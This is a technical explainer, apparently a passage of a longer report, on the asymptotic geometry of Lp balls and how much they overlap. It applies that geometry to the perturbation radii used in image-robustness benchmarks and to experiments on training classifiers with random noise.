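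The coordinates of a random point in an Lp ball are not independent, because a large change in one value leaves less room for the rest. The sampling method used for the overlap experiment handles this dependence by starting from independent draws. Schechtman and Zinn used the same approach in *On the volume of the intersection of two L_p^n balls* to measure how much of one ball remains after removing a multiple of another. Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005) gave similar constructions for several distributions on the ball in *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the l_p^n-ball*.

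A random point X in the Lp ball of radius r can be written as

X = r × w^(1/d) × Y / (Lp size of Y)

Here w is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is a list of d independent values, each with density proportional to exp(−|x|^p / p). The earlier recipe used exp(−|x|^p). Prochno, Thäle and Turchi (2018), in *Geometry of l_p^n-balls*, point out that the difference doesn't matter because it only rescales Y, and the division cancels the scale. The extra p is convenient because it makes the average of |Y_i|^p exactly 1 for each entry Y_i.

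For the L1 ball, the absolute values of Y's coordinates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and an average square of 2. By the law of large numbers, 3,072 such values sum to about 3,072, and their squares sum to about 6,144. Y therefore has an L1 norm of about 3,072 and an L2 norm of about √6,144, or 78.4. Dividing the L2 norm by the L1 norm and multiplying by the radius of 100 gives an L2 norm of about 2.55 for a random point in the ball. The factor w^(1/d) is too close to 1 to matter.

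The same steps work for any p and any finite q. If M_p(q) is the average of |Y|^q, the q-th powers sum to about d × M_p(q) and the p-th powers to about d. Taking roots and dividing gives

Lq norm of X ≈ r × d^(1/q − 1/p) × M_p(q)^(1/q)

Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle (2017), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for random vectors in l_p^n-balls*, calculate the average, which simplifies to

M_p(q) = p^(q/p) × Γ((q + 1)/p) / Γ(1/p)

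For the L-infinity ball, where the values are uniform between −1 and 1, it is 1/(q + 1).

For the L1 ball of radius 100, the typical L2 norm is 2.55, only √2 times the smallest L2 norm on the surface, which occurs at the centres of the faces. The distant corners hardly affect the typical norm.

### The threshold theorem

The mathematical question behind the jump predates its use in machine learning. Vitali Milman asked Schechtman and Zinn how much of an L1 ball is left after removing a multiple of an L2 ball. Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger then proved in 1991 that the overlap has a sharp threshold. *The maximum entropy principle and volumetric properties of Orlicz balls* (Kabluchko and Prochno, 2020) restates and extends this result.

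To state the theorem, rescale an Lp ball and an Lq ball so that each has volume 1, with p and q different and q finite. Then multiply the radius of the Lq ball by a fixed number t. There is a threshold T(p, q), which depends only on p and q, such that as d grows the share of the Lp ball inside the enlarged or shrunken Lq ball tends to

- 0 if t is below the threshold,
- 1/2 if t equals the threshold,
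- 1 if t is above the threshold.

The threshold follows from the typical norm once the radii at equal volume are known. For large d, the d-th root of the volume of the Lp ball of radius 1 is close to c_p × d^(−1/p), where c_p = 2 × (pe)^(1/p) × Γ(1 + 1/p), and c_p is 2 for L-infinity. The threshold is then

T(p, q) = M_p(q)^(1/q) × c_q / c_p

For the share of the L1 ball inside the L2 ball, M is 2, c_1 is 2e (about 5.44) and c_2 is √(2πe) (about 4.13), so the threshold is 1.075. The L2 ball must have a radius 7.5 per cent above the equal-volume radius to contain half of the L1 ball. For the share of the L2 ball inside the L1 ball, the threshold is 1.050.

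The original proof used the law of large numbers, which determines the limiting overlap above and below the threshold but not at it. According to Juhos and Prochno (2021), in *Spectral flatness and the volume of intersections of p-ellipsoids*, the case at the threshold stayed open for nearly a decade. Schmuckenschläger first found the limit of 1/2 for random points from the L-infinity ball, and a couple of years later proved it for the other balls with a central limit theorem. Typical deviations of a norm from its limiting value are approximately symmetric, so at the threshold about half of the points fall on each side.

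### Why the threshold is above 1

The threshold cannot be below 1, because when t is less than 1 the Lq ball has only t^d times the volume of the Lp ball and can cover at most that fraction of it. At d = 3,072, an Lq ball with 99 per cent of the equal-volume radius can cover at most about 4 × 10^-14 of the Lp ball.

The threshold is strictly greater than 1 whenever the shapes differ, which can be shown using entropy. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, and its exponential acts like a volume per coordinate. For the values Y that generate the Lp ball, this exponential equals c_p. Kabluchko and Prochno explain that these distributions appear because they have the largest entropy among all distributions with a given average p-th power.

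For L1 and L2, the comparison is between an exponential distribution with random signs and a normal distribution, both scaled to have an average square of 2. The exponential of the entropy is 5.44 for the first and 5.84 for the second, since the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given average square. Their ratio is 1.075, the threshold found above. In effect, points from the L1 ball have the L2 norm of points from an L2 ball larger than the one with the same volume.

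### Two thresholds and the range between them

Each pair of balls has one threshold for each direction. Fix an Lq ball of radius R and let the radius r of the Lp ball vary. Most of the Lp ball lies inside the Lq ball while the typical Lq norm of its points is below R, which means

r < R × d^(1/p − 1/q) / M_p(q)^(1/q)

The Lp ball contains most of the Lq ball when the typical Lp norm of the Lq ball's points is below r:

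r > R × d^(1/p − 1/q) × M_q(p)^(1/p)

The no-overlap range lies between these radii. Dividing the second limit by the first gives its width:

width = M_p(q)^(1/q) × M_q(p)^(1/p)

The radius R and the power of d cancel, so for finite p and q the width is the same for small and large images, although the radii at which the range begins and ends change with d. Swapping p and q doesn't change the width. The width also equals T(p, q) × T(q, p), and both thresholds exceed 1, so every pair of different norms has a no-overlap range.

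For L1 and L2, the two factors are √2 and √(2/π), so the width is 2/√π, or about 1.13. With the L2 radius fixed at 4 and d = 3,072, the two limits are

4 × √3,072 / √2 ≈ 157 and 4 × √3,072 × √(2/π) ≈ 177

For L0.5 and L2, M_0.5(2) is 7.5 and M_2(0.5) is about 0.822. The square root of the first times the square of the second is 2.74 × 0.676, or about 1.85. For L-infinity, the lower limit is exactly 0.125, because the average square of its values is 1/3 and 4 × √3 / √3,072 = 0.125. Its upper limit needs a separate calculation, because L-infinity depends on the largest change rather than a sum.

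| Other ball | Mostly inside the L2 ball up to | Same volume as the L2 ball at | Contains most of the L2 ball from | Width of the no-overlap range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | about 249,000 | about 381,000 | about 460,000 | 1.85 |
| L1 | 157 | 169 | 177 | 1.13 |
| L-infinity | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.27 | 2.1 |

L1 therefore differs from the others only in degree: it also has a no-overlap range, but a narrow one.

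The width formula also applies to pairs that do not include L2. For L0.5 and L1 it gives 3π/8, or about 1.18, so these two balls also nest for most choices of radius. The width is much larger for L1 and L-infinity, about 4.2 at d = 3,072. There, an L1 ball is mostly inside an L-infinity ball until its radius is about 366 times as large, and it contains most of the L-infinity ball only once its radius is 1,536 times as large.

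### L1 and L2 balls of equal volume are almost disjoint

The earlier comparison found L1 and L2 balls of equal volume almost disjoint because their radii fall inside the no-overlap range. When the L2 radius is 4, that range runs from an L1 radius of 157 to 177, and the L1 ball of equal volume has a radius of 169.

The theorem of Araujo and colleagues on L-infinity and L2 balls of equal volume is one case of a general pattern. Equal volume always falls between the two limits, so the shared fraction tends to zero for any two different norms with p and q above 0. The overlap between L1 and L2 balls of equal volume also vanishes, so the theorem does not show that L-infinity is unusually different from L2.

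The pairs differ in how much the radius must change to leave the no-overlap range. Starting from equal volume, an L1 ball has to shrink by 7 per cent to lie mostly inside the L2 ball, or grow by 5 per cent to contain most of it. An L-infinity ball has to shrink by 16 per cent or grow by 79 per cent. Siedel and colleagues found heavy nesting for L1 because most of the radii they plotted lie outside the narrow no-overlap range, not because L1 and L2 balls of similar volume overlap.

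### How narrow is each jump?

A law of large numbers shows that the norms settle down, but not how closely they cluster at a given d. Kabluchko and colleagues answer this with a central limit theorem. For finite q, the relative deviation of the Lq norm from its typical value approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s/√d, where

s² = (1/q²) × (Γ(1/p) × Γ((2q + 1)/p) / Γ((q + 1)/p)² − 1) − 1/p

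For points from the L-infinity ball, s² is simply 1/(2q + 1).

For points from the L1 ball measured in L2, Γ(1) is 1, Γ(3) is 2 and Γ(5) is 24. The formula gives (24/4 − 1)/4 − 1 = 1/4, so s is 0.5. Dividing s by √3,072 gives a standard deviation of 0.9 per cent. It would be 1.8 per cent at the 784 dimensions of MNIST and about 0.13 per cent at the 150,528 dimensions of ImageNet. Larger images make each jump steeper but don't change the ratio between the positions of the L1 and L2 jumps.

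The next table converts these deviations into radii for CIFAR-10, with the L2 radius still at 4.

| Other ball | Its share inside the L2 ball falls from 90% to 10% between | The L2 ball's share inside it rises from 10% to 90% between |
|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | about 238,000 and 261,000 | about 455,000 and 465,000 |
| L1 | 155.0 and 158.6 | 175.8 and 178.0 |
| L-infinity | 0.1237 and 0.1263 | 0.243 and 0.299 |

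Even for L1, the two jumps occur over separate ranges of radii. At a radius of 165, both shares are tiny. In a low-dimensional space, the jumps would be gradual enough to run together, which is why drawings of a diamond and a disc don't show a range with almost no overlap.

The normal approximation is accurate near the middle of each jump but fails far from it. When the L1 and L2 balls have equal volume, the fraction of the L1 ball inside the L2 ball must equal the fraction of the L2 ball inside the L1 ball. Yet the approximation gives about 5 × 10^-15 for the first fraction and about 5 × 10^-23 for the second. A large-deviation estimate puts both at about 10^-20.

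### The largest change behaves differently

The 3,072 coordinate changes in a random point from the L2 ball of radius 4 behave like independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 4/√3,072, or 0.072. The point's L-infinity norm is the largest of these changes in absolute value. More coordinates give more chances of an extreme draw, so this maximum grows relative to a typical change.

Kabluchko and colleagues show that the maximum, suitably rescaled, follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extremes. In units of the standard deviation, the distribution is centred near

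√(2 ln d) − ln(π ln d) / (2√(2 ln d))

which is 3.60 at d = 3,072. The median is slightly higher, at about 3.69. Multiplying by 0.072 gives a radius of 0.27, and comparing this with the lower limit of 0.125 gives the width of 2.1.

The published theorem has a sign error. Its statement adds the correction term, but the constants in the proof show that the term should be subtracted. Using the printed statement for this calculation would give a radius of about 0.32 instead of 0.27.

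Because of the first term, the width for L-infinity and L2 grows slowly but without limit, like the square root of the logarithm of d. It is about 1.9 for MNIST, 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.6 for ImageNet.

Sonnleitner and Thäle (2023), in *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls*, addressed a case that earlier work had skipped, where the enclosing ball is L-infinity. They proved that, for any finite p ≥ 1, the share of an Lp ball inside a fixed multiple of the equal-volume L-infinity ball tends to zero as the dimension d grows. To prevent this, the multiple has to grow like (log d)^(1/p), which is √(log d) for L2 and log d for L1.

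The upper jump for L-infinity is also broader than the rest. The radius of the L-infinity ball must grow by over 20 per cent to raise the share of the L2 ball inside it from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with just over 1 per cent for L1. This is because the L-infinity norm is a maximum, which depends on one or two extreme draws whose effects do not average out.

### The volume that stays outside

Even when a share is close to 100 per cent, the missing part can matter, and its size depends strongly on the norm. Schechtman and Zinn proved that for p below q, the part of an Lp ball outside a sufficiently large multiple of an Lq ball shrinks like exp(−c × d^(p/q)), where c depends on the norms and the multiple. For L1 points and an L2 ball, the exponent grows with √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. For L0.5 points, it grows only with the fourth root of d, which is 7.4. For L-infinity points and an L2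 ball, where p is larger than q, Kabluchko and colleagues found that the exponent grows with d itself.

In the following example, the other ball's radius is 20 per cent below the value at which half of that ball would be inside the L2 ball.

| Ball | Radius | Approximate share outside the L2 ball of radius 4 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 10^-244 |
| L1 | 125 | 10^-23 |
| L0.5 | 199,000 | a few in 100,000 |

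The difference comes from how a point can have an unusually large L2 norm. In the L-infinity ball, no single change can exceed the radius, so thousands of changes must all be larger than usual. In the L1 and L0.5 balls, one very large change is enough, so the points with unusually large L2 norms lie towards the corners, where most of the permitted change goes into one value. These points are far more common in the L0.5 ball than in the L1 ball because a single large change uses up little of the L0.5 limit.

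Over a training run with 940,000 noise patterns, L0.5 noise of this radius would include dozens of patterns outside the L2 ball, while L1 and L-infinity noise would almost certainly include none.

### Exponents below 1, and L0

The L0.5 figures need theorems that hold below p = 1, where the balls are no longer convex. Kabluchko and colleagues state their results only for p of at least 1. Prochno and colleagues do the same in their survey, though they remark that many of the arguments do not require a true norm.

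Juhos and Prochno fill the gap with threshold and central limit theorems that cover every p above 0, including infinity, and every finite q above 0. Their theorems concern ellipsoids, but setting all the axes equal gives ordinary balls, for which the limit at the threshold is 1/2. Kabluchko and Prochno also describe the 1991 theorem as covering exponents below 1. Schechtman and Zinn remark that their bounds extend to all p above 0, but they did not work out the constants.

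The approximations are less accurate for small p, because a few large changes account for much of the L2 norm. For L0.5, the L2 norm has a standard deviation of 3.6 per cent, four times that for L1, and its distribution is lopsided. The formula's limit of 249,000 is therefore slightly different from the actual value at which half of the points lie inside, which is 250,000. At p = 0.25 the standard deviation is about 19 per cent, so the jump at d = 3,072 is no longer sharp.

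The no-overlap range also widens quickly as p falls. The formula gives a width of about 6.1 at p = 0.25, and the width grows without bound as p approaches 0.

None of these theorems applies to L0, but one direction of the overlap follows directly from the definitions. A random point in an L2 ball changes every value, so it falls outside any L0 ball that doesn't allow every value to change.

### Several norms at once

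A designer who wants robustness under several norms may ask how often a random perturbation satisfies two limits at once. Kabluchko and colleagues extend the central limit theorem to this case. If an Lp ball is at its threshold with each of two other balls, half of its points lie in each. The share that lies in both differs from the quarter that independence would give, because the norms of a random point are correlated.

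For example, a random point from the L-infinity ball of radius 0.125 has about an even chance of lying in the L2 ball of radius 4, and about the same chance of lying in the L1 ball of radius 192. Its L1 and L2 norms have a correlation of about 0.97, because larger changes raise both, so it lies in both balls about 46 per cent of the time. For this kind of noise, either limit excludes little that the other allows, though it could still exclude some adversarial perturbations that the other allows.

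### Other shapes

Mathematicians have found the same kind of jump for many other shapes, so it is not specific to Lp norms. Juhos and Prochno found it for ellipsoids, which allow larger changes to some values than to others. Suppose half the axes of an L2 ellipsoid are twice as long as the rest, and its volume equals that of an ordinary L2 ball. The ellipsoid must be scaled up by about 12 per cent before it contains most of the ball. Two threat models that use the same norm can therefore be almost disjoint at equal volume if they weight the pixels differently.

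Kabluchko and Prochno proved a threshold for Orlicz balls, which replace the p-th power with any suitable convex function of each change. Sonnleitner and Thäle list further results for simplices and mixed-norm balls, and prove their own results for Schatten balls, where a matrix's size is computed from its eigenvalues.

The most recent extension is to Lorentz balls, whose norm ranks the changes by size and weights each one according to its rank. Matzberger and Prochno (2026), in *Large deviations and the asymptotic geometry of Lorentz balls*, found that these balls too have a threshold of at least 1, below which the shared volume falls exponentially with the dimension. The usual construction from independent draws does not work for these balls because the weight on each change depends on all the others, so Matzberger and Prochno used the distribution with the largest entropy instead.

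## How far do the balls used in robustness benchmarks overlap?

CIFAR-10 benchmarks use an L2 radius of 0.5, one-eighth of the radius in the overlap experiment, so the no-overlap range for the L-infinity radius runs from about 4/255 to 8.5/255. The usual L-infinity radius of 8/255 is just below the top of that range.

### Which radii are customary?

The best-established radii are those of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took them from earlier papers, which chose them so that no perturbation within the radius should change an image's true label. They are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. Under L-infinity there are 98 for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet,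 and under L2 there are 20 for CIFAR-10. There is no list for L1, for L0, or for L2 on ImageNet.

The radii for those cases come from individual research papers. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) used an L1 radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, following an earlier study of robustness to several norms. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) kept that radius and noted that researchers choose the radii so that no ball contains another. For ImageNet they used an L1 radius of 255 and an L2 radius of 2, choosing the L2 radius partly because robust accuracy at that radius was still around 40 per cent. The paper mentions an L2 radius of 3 only as the training radius of one of the starting models.

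L1 radii also depend on the classifier under test. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) still uses radii of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 255 on ImageNet for adversarially trained models, but its main radii for ordinary models are 4 and 20.

L0 has no standard budget, and papers may count either changed pixels or changed colour values. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) allows 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It counts a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, so 20 pixels can mean 60 changed values. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests 24 pixels and, separately, 24 colour values on CIFAR-10, and 50 or 150 pixels on ImageNet. It stresses that the two ways of counting give different threat models.

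### The shares for CIFAR-10

The typical size of a random point in each norm settles most of the comparisons. The figures here ignore the limits on pixel values.

| Random point from | L1 norm | L2 norm | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball, radius 12 | 12 | 0.31 | about 0.033 |
| L2 ball, radius 0.5 | 22.1 | 0.5 | about 0.033 |
| L-infinity ball, radius 8/255 | 48.2 | 1.00 | 0.031 |

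A random point from the L1 ball has an L2 norm of 0.31, well within the L2 radius of 0.5. A random point from the L2 ball has an L1 norm of 22.1, far above the L1 radius of 12. Random points from the L-infinity ball lie far outside both the L1 and L2 balls.

The last column is less clear-cut, because 0.033 is only slightly more than 8/255, or 0.0314. For the share of the L2 ball inside the L-infinity ball, the calculation runs as follows:

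1. The changes in a random point from the L2 ball behave like normal draws with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,072, or 0.00902.
2. The L-infinity radius is therefore 3.48 standard deviations.
3. A normal draw goes beyond that, in either direction, with probability 0.000506. Among 3,072 values, 1.55 do so on average.
4. The chance that none does is about exp(−1.55), or 21 per cent.

The same calculation works for the L1 ball, with an exponential distribution for the absolute changes. The average absolute change is 12/3,072, or 0.0039, and the L-infinity radius is 8.03 times that. Each change exceeds the radius with probability exp(−8.03), so on average almost exactly one value in the image does. The chance that no value exceeds it is about exp(−1), or 37 per cent.

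The share of the L2 ball inside the L-infinity ball is 0.21, and the L2 ball has about 10^-696.5 times the volume of the L-infinity ball. Multiplying these two numbers gives the share of the L-infinity ball inside the L2 ball, which is about 10^-697.

| Ball A | Ball B | Share of A inside B | Share of B inside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 21% | 10^-697 |
| L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | all but about 10^-42 | 10^-751 |
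| L1, 12 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 37% | 10^-1448 |

By volume, the L1 threat model is redundant given the L2 one. Neither is redundant given the L-infinity model, although sizeable shares of both the L1 and L2 balls lie inside the L-infinity ball.

The 21 per cent figure is very sensitive to the L-infinity radius. It would be under 0.1 per cent at 7/255 and about 75 per cent at 9/255. The 37 per cent figure is nearly as sensitive to the L1 radius. An L1 ball of radius 9.4 would have 90 per cent of its volume inside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and one of radius 13.4 would have only 10 per cent. At the L1 radius of 4 that Shirian and colleagues use for ordinary models, all but about one ten-millionth of the L1 ball's volume lies inside that L-infinity ball. Nobody chose the benchmark radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12 with these shares in mind, so it is largely an accident that the balls overlap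 partially rather than almost completely or not at all.

The L2 0.5 ball has a small volume, but nearly four-fifths of it lies outside the L-infinity 8/255 ball. It therefore isn't a smaller version of the same threat, although it may well be a weaker one. Bunzel reports that robust models on the CIFAR-10 L2 leaderboard lose an average of 3.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, while models on the L-infinity leaderboard lose 7.6 points. Bunzel considers this consistent with L2 0.5 being the weaker threat.

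### The shares for ImageNet

The usual ImageNet input has 150,528 values. A point drawn uniformly at random from the L-infinity ball of radius 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 4/255 × √(150,528/3), which is 3.51. The norm varies little from point to point at this dimension, so almost all such points lie outside an L2 ball of radius 3.

A random point from the L2 ball almost always lies outside the L-infinity ball. Its changes to the pixel values have a standard deviation of 3/√150,528, or 0.0077, and the L-infinity radius is only 2.03 times as large. About 6,400 of the changes therefore exceed the radius, and one would be enough to put the point outside.

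| Ball A | Ball B | Share of A inside B | Share of B inside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 3 | L-infinity, 4/255 | about 10^-4458 | about 10^-3256 |
| L1, 255 | L2, 3 | practically all | below 10^-80000 |
| L1, 255 | L-infinity, 4/255 | about 6 in 10 million | below 10^-80000 |

The L2 and L-infinity balls are nearly disjoint because their radii give them close to equal volumes. An L2 radius of 2.95 would make the volumes equal, the case that the theorem of Araujo and colleagues covers. At an L2 radius of 2, the overlap is at most about 10^-160 of either ball's volume. At 3.6, the L2 ball would contain practically all of the L-infinity ball.

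The overlap between L2 and L-infinity balls therefore depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 a fifth of the L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball, and on ImageNet practically none does. The difference comes from both the radii and the dimension, so saying that the two balls do or do not overlap means little without specifying both.

### The shares for L0

An L0 ball contains none of the volume of any other ball, but random L0 noise can fall inside the other balls. Suppose the L0 budget allows 24 single values to change, and the noise again sets each chosen value to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

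On a mid-grey image, 24 changes of 0.5 give an L1 norm of exactly 12, so every such perturbation lies on the surface of the L1 ball. Its L2 norm is 2.45, nearly five times the L2 radius, and its largest change is 16 times the L-infinity radius. On an entirely black image, 58 per cent of draws change at most 12 of the 24 values and therefore lie within the L1 ball.

The overlap between L0 noise and the L1 benchmark ball can disappear if the L0 budget counts pixels instead of values. Twenty pixels contain 60 values, so on the grey image the noise has an L1 norm of 30, and on the black image fewer than two draws in a million stay within the L1 radius of 12.

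### What the limits on pixel values change

The calculations so far include points that are not valid images, because some of their values fall below 0 or above 1. Croce and Hein argue in *Mind the Box* that the real threat model is the part of the ball that contains valid images, and that the difference matters most for L1. An L1 ball of radius 12 includes points where one value changes by 12, but no value in a valid image can change by more than 1. The L2 and L-infinity benchmark balls stay within that limit, since they allow no single value to change by more than 0.5 and 0.031 respectively.

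Around a mid-grey image, the limits on pixel values remove nothing from the L2 and L-infinity balls. They remove only about 10^-53 of the L1 ball's volume, because random points in it almost never change any value by more than 0.5. But the removed part includes every corner of the L1 ball, so the largest L2 norm in the ball falls from 12 to 2.45, the norm of a perturbation that changes 24 values by 0.5 each.

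An entirely black image loses far more volume, leaving about 10^-925 of each ball, because pixel values can only increase. The overlap shares stay practically the same, because the norms depend only on the absolute sizes of the changes, and those have the same distribution in the remaining part.

The benchmark share varies between images because values close to a limit, but not at it, alter it. Suppose every value in the image is 0.005. Downward changes can then be no larger than 0.005, but random points still use nearly all of the permitted L2 norm, so the upward changes have to be larger. More of them exceed 8/255, and the share of the valid L2 ball inside the L-infinity ball drops from 21 per cent to well under 1 per cent.

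Limiting input values to between 0 and 1 also changes which L1 perturbations do the most damage. If a classifier's error is linear in the changes to its input, the worst valid perturbation pushes the most sensitive value to 0 or 1, then the next most sensitive, until the total change reaches 12.

Croce and Hein calculate how many values this takes on average when the image's values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For a radius of 12, they prove that the average is at least 18.5 and report that the exact figure is more than twice the radius, or above 24. A perturbation that changes about 24 values in this way has an L2 norm of about 2.8.

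Ignoring the valid input range can also make a test too easy. Earlier L1 attacks moved a perturbation back into the L1 ball and then clipped values outside the valid range, which often left its L1 norm below the allowed 12. Croce and Hein show that this makes the attack miss parts of the threat model, and they instead compute the nearest point that satisfies both constraints.

### Twelve values that the volume hides

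The L1 ball of radius 12 lies almost entirely inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5, but some of its perturbations are far outside the L2 ball. For example, changing twelve values in an image from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of 12, which the L1 threat model allows. Its L2 norm is √12, or about 3.46, nearly seven times the L2 radius. Its largest change is 1, about 32 times the L-infinity radius.

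No valid image in the L1 ball of radius 12 can be more than √12 ≈ 3.46 from the original in L2. If no value changes by more than c, each squared change is at most c times the absolute change, so the squared L2 norm is at most 12c. The limits on pixel values set c to 1, which gives the bound.

Shirian and colleagues study this kind of set by adding a cap on each value to the usual L1 budget. A cap of 8/255 keeps the part of the L1 ball that lies inside the L-infinity benchmark ball, which is 37 per cent of the L1 ball's volume. Some of that part is still outside the L2 ball, because its perturbations can have L2 norms of up to 0.61. A cap of 5/255 lowers that maximum to 0.49, which puts every remaining perturbation inside the L2 ball. But that cap keeps less than a billionth of the L1 ball's volume, although almost all of the volume was inside the L2 ball without any cap.

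Attacks can succeed with perturbations less concentrated than the twelve-value one. Across 18 tests on ordinary classifiers, Shirian and colleagues found that attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success when the change to each value was capped at 32/255 or less.

A proof has to cover perturbations concentrated in a few coordinates, even if an attack would not use them. So a certificate for the L2 ball of radius 0.5 guarantees an L1 radius of only 0.5, and the L1 benchmark radius is 24 times as large.

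## Does overlap predict protection against random noise under another norm?

Training a classifier on random noise from one norm usually protects it against random noise from others, but the overlap between the balls does not reliably predict how much. Most of the evidence comes from the training experiments that Siedel and colleagues later tried to explain with their overlap curves.

They trained three network architectures (DenseNet, Wide ResNet and ResNeXt) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in a hundred classes, and Tiny ImageNet has images of 64 by 64 pixels, so d = 12,288. They trained some classifiers with noise from a single norm at a single radius, and others with a mixture.

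To score a classifier, they tested it under random noise from nine norms, from L0 to L-infinity, at ten strengths each. The score is the average of the 90 error rates, so each norm contributes one-ninth of it. These are the averages for DenseNet on CIFAR-100:

| Training noise | Average error under noise |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7% |
| L0, 3% of values | 47.3% |
| L-infinity, radius 0.04 | 37.4% |
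| L2, radius 2.5 | 35.1% |
| L1, radius 100 | 34.1% |

Without noise in training, the same network misclassifies 23.2 per cent of clean images, so the test noise more than doubles its error.

### Which noise protects against which

Siedel and colleagues found that training on random noise under any norm except L0 helped against noise under every norm except L0. Training on L0 noise protected strongly against L0 noise, but it protected less against noise under the other norms than training on those norms did. The researchers had expected each classifier to do best against the norm it had trained on, partly because balls of different norms differ so much in volume.

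Noise from lower norms also worked better for training. Classifiers trained on L0.5 or L1 noise did better against L-infinity noise than classifiers trained on L-infinity noise. Siedel and colleagues compared classifiers by relative accuracy, setting the best classifier's accuracy to 100 per cent for each test noise and then averaging over architectures, datasets and radii. The ranking depends on the training radii they chose, since a norm can rank low simply because its training noise was weak.

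Training on strong noise also protected against faint noise. Barely visible noise raised the error of an ordinary DenseNet by 17.2 per cent of its clean error on CIFAR-10 and by 12.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. Training on noise from any norm other than L0 almost eliminated this increase.

### Nine norms against three

If most norms are redundant as training noise, a classifier trained without them should perform almost as well. Siedel and colleagues compared C1, a mixture of all nine norms, with C2, a mixture of only L0, L2 and L-infinity. A third mixture, C3, differs from C1 in noise strength. The table gives the change in error relative to training without noise, in percentage points, averaged over the three architectures. The CIFAR columns combine both CIFAR datasets.

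| Mixture | CIFAR, under noise | CIFAR, clean | Tiny ImageNet, under noise | Tiny ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −27.4 | +2.5 | −14.7 | +1.5 |
| C2 | −27.9 | +1.8 | −15.5 | +0.4 |
| C3 | −25.8 | +1.1 | −12.1 | −0.1 |

Leaving out six norms did not reduce protection on average, and clean accuracy fell less. Changing the noise strengths affected the noise error more than removing two-thirds of the norms did.

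The result still holds when developers combine noise with other ways of altering the training images. Siedel and colleagues report DenseNet results for C1 and C2, each combined with mixup, AugMix and TrivialAugment in turn, on each of the three datasets. In these nine comparisons, the average errors under noise differ by at most about 0.8 points. C2 has the lower average error under noise in six comparisons and the lower clean error in eight.

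This is good evidence that at least the six omitted norms are redundant when judged by measured robustness. It doesn't show that a single norm above L0 would be enough, because C2 keeps both L2 and L-infinity. For future work, Siedel and colleagues suggest reducing the share of L-infinity noise and replacing L2 with L0.5, L1 or Gaussian noise.

The average could also hide a trade-off, with C2 doing better than C1 on the L0 tests and slightly worse on the others. If each mixture draws its norms equally often, L0 supplies a third of the noise in C2 but only a ninth in C1, and only L0 training protects well against L0 noise. Separate errors for each test norm would show whether this happened.

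### How well does shared volume explain the pattern?

Siedel and colleagues explain the transfer by arguing that noises with p above 0 mostly fall in the same region of the input space, so training on one amounts to training on the others. Their overlap curves agree with two of the results: L0 noise rarely overlaps with an L2 ball and transfers poorly, and L1 noise, whose ball nests with the L2 ball at most radii, transfers well.

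The explanation has trouble with L-infinity noise, as they partly acknowledge: they find it interesting that other norms give the best protection against it.

If coverage determined protection, L-infinity training would protect better against L-infinity noise than L0.5 training does, but it protects less well. With L0.5 training noise of radius 150,000, L-infinity noise falls mostly inside the L0.5 ball up to an L-infinity radius of about 0.036. The tests go up to 0.15, and between those two radii neither ball contains a notable share of the other. A random point from the L0.5 ball typically changes about 47 values by more than 0.15, so it lies far outside even the largest L-infinity ball in the tests.

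Nesting also poorly describes the noise used in training, because random points lie close to the surface of their ball. Training noise from the L2 ball of radius 2.5 will in practice never land in the L2 ball of radius 0.25, so a classifier that withstands the fainter noise has generalised from one shell to another. It must also generalise to withstand stronger noise from the same norm, because those test points lie outside the training ball.

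So even within one norm, where the smaller ball lies entirely inside the larger one, the training and test points do not share a region in the way coverage requires.

### A second explanation: the length of the noise

When a classifier is nearly linear around an image, the effect of random noise depends mostly on the noise's L2 norm, or length. Two random noises of the same length therefore have about the same effect, even if they come from balls that barely overlap.

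To see why, suppose a classifier decides by a weighted sum of the input values, with weights w. Random noise changes value i by v_i, which shifts the sum by

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

In every Lp ball, each v_i is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the other changes are. The terms are therefore uncorrelated and average zero, so their variances add. The average square is also the same for every v_i. If L is the typical (root-mean-square) length of the noise, that average square is L²/d, which gives

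standard deviation of the shift = (L2 norm of w) × L / √d

Dividing the shift by the L2 norm of w gives the distance that the noise typically moves the image towards or away from the decision boundary, which is L/√d. This distance depends on p and the radius only through L.

For example, noise of length 2.5 at d = 3,072 typically moves a CIFAR image about 0.045 toward or away from the decision boundary. If the boundary is 0.1 away, the shift must exceed 2.2 standard deviations to change the predicted class, which happens about 1.3 per cent of the time. Doubling the length raises this to about 13 per cent. The same percentages apply to random noise from an L1 ball of radius 98, an L2 ball of radius 2.5 or an L-infinity ball of radius 0.078, since all three give noise of length 2.5. The percentages hold if the shift roughly follows a normal distribution, as it does when the classifier spreads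 its weight over many input values.

Franceschi and colleagues' analysis of random noise contains this rule, but they don't state it in terms of length. Their proof bounds the variance of the shift within constant factors for every p ≥ 1, and the symmetry of the balls makes this result exact.

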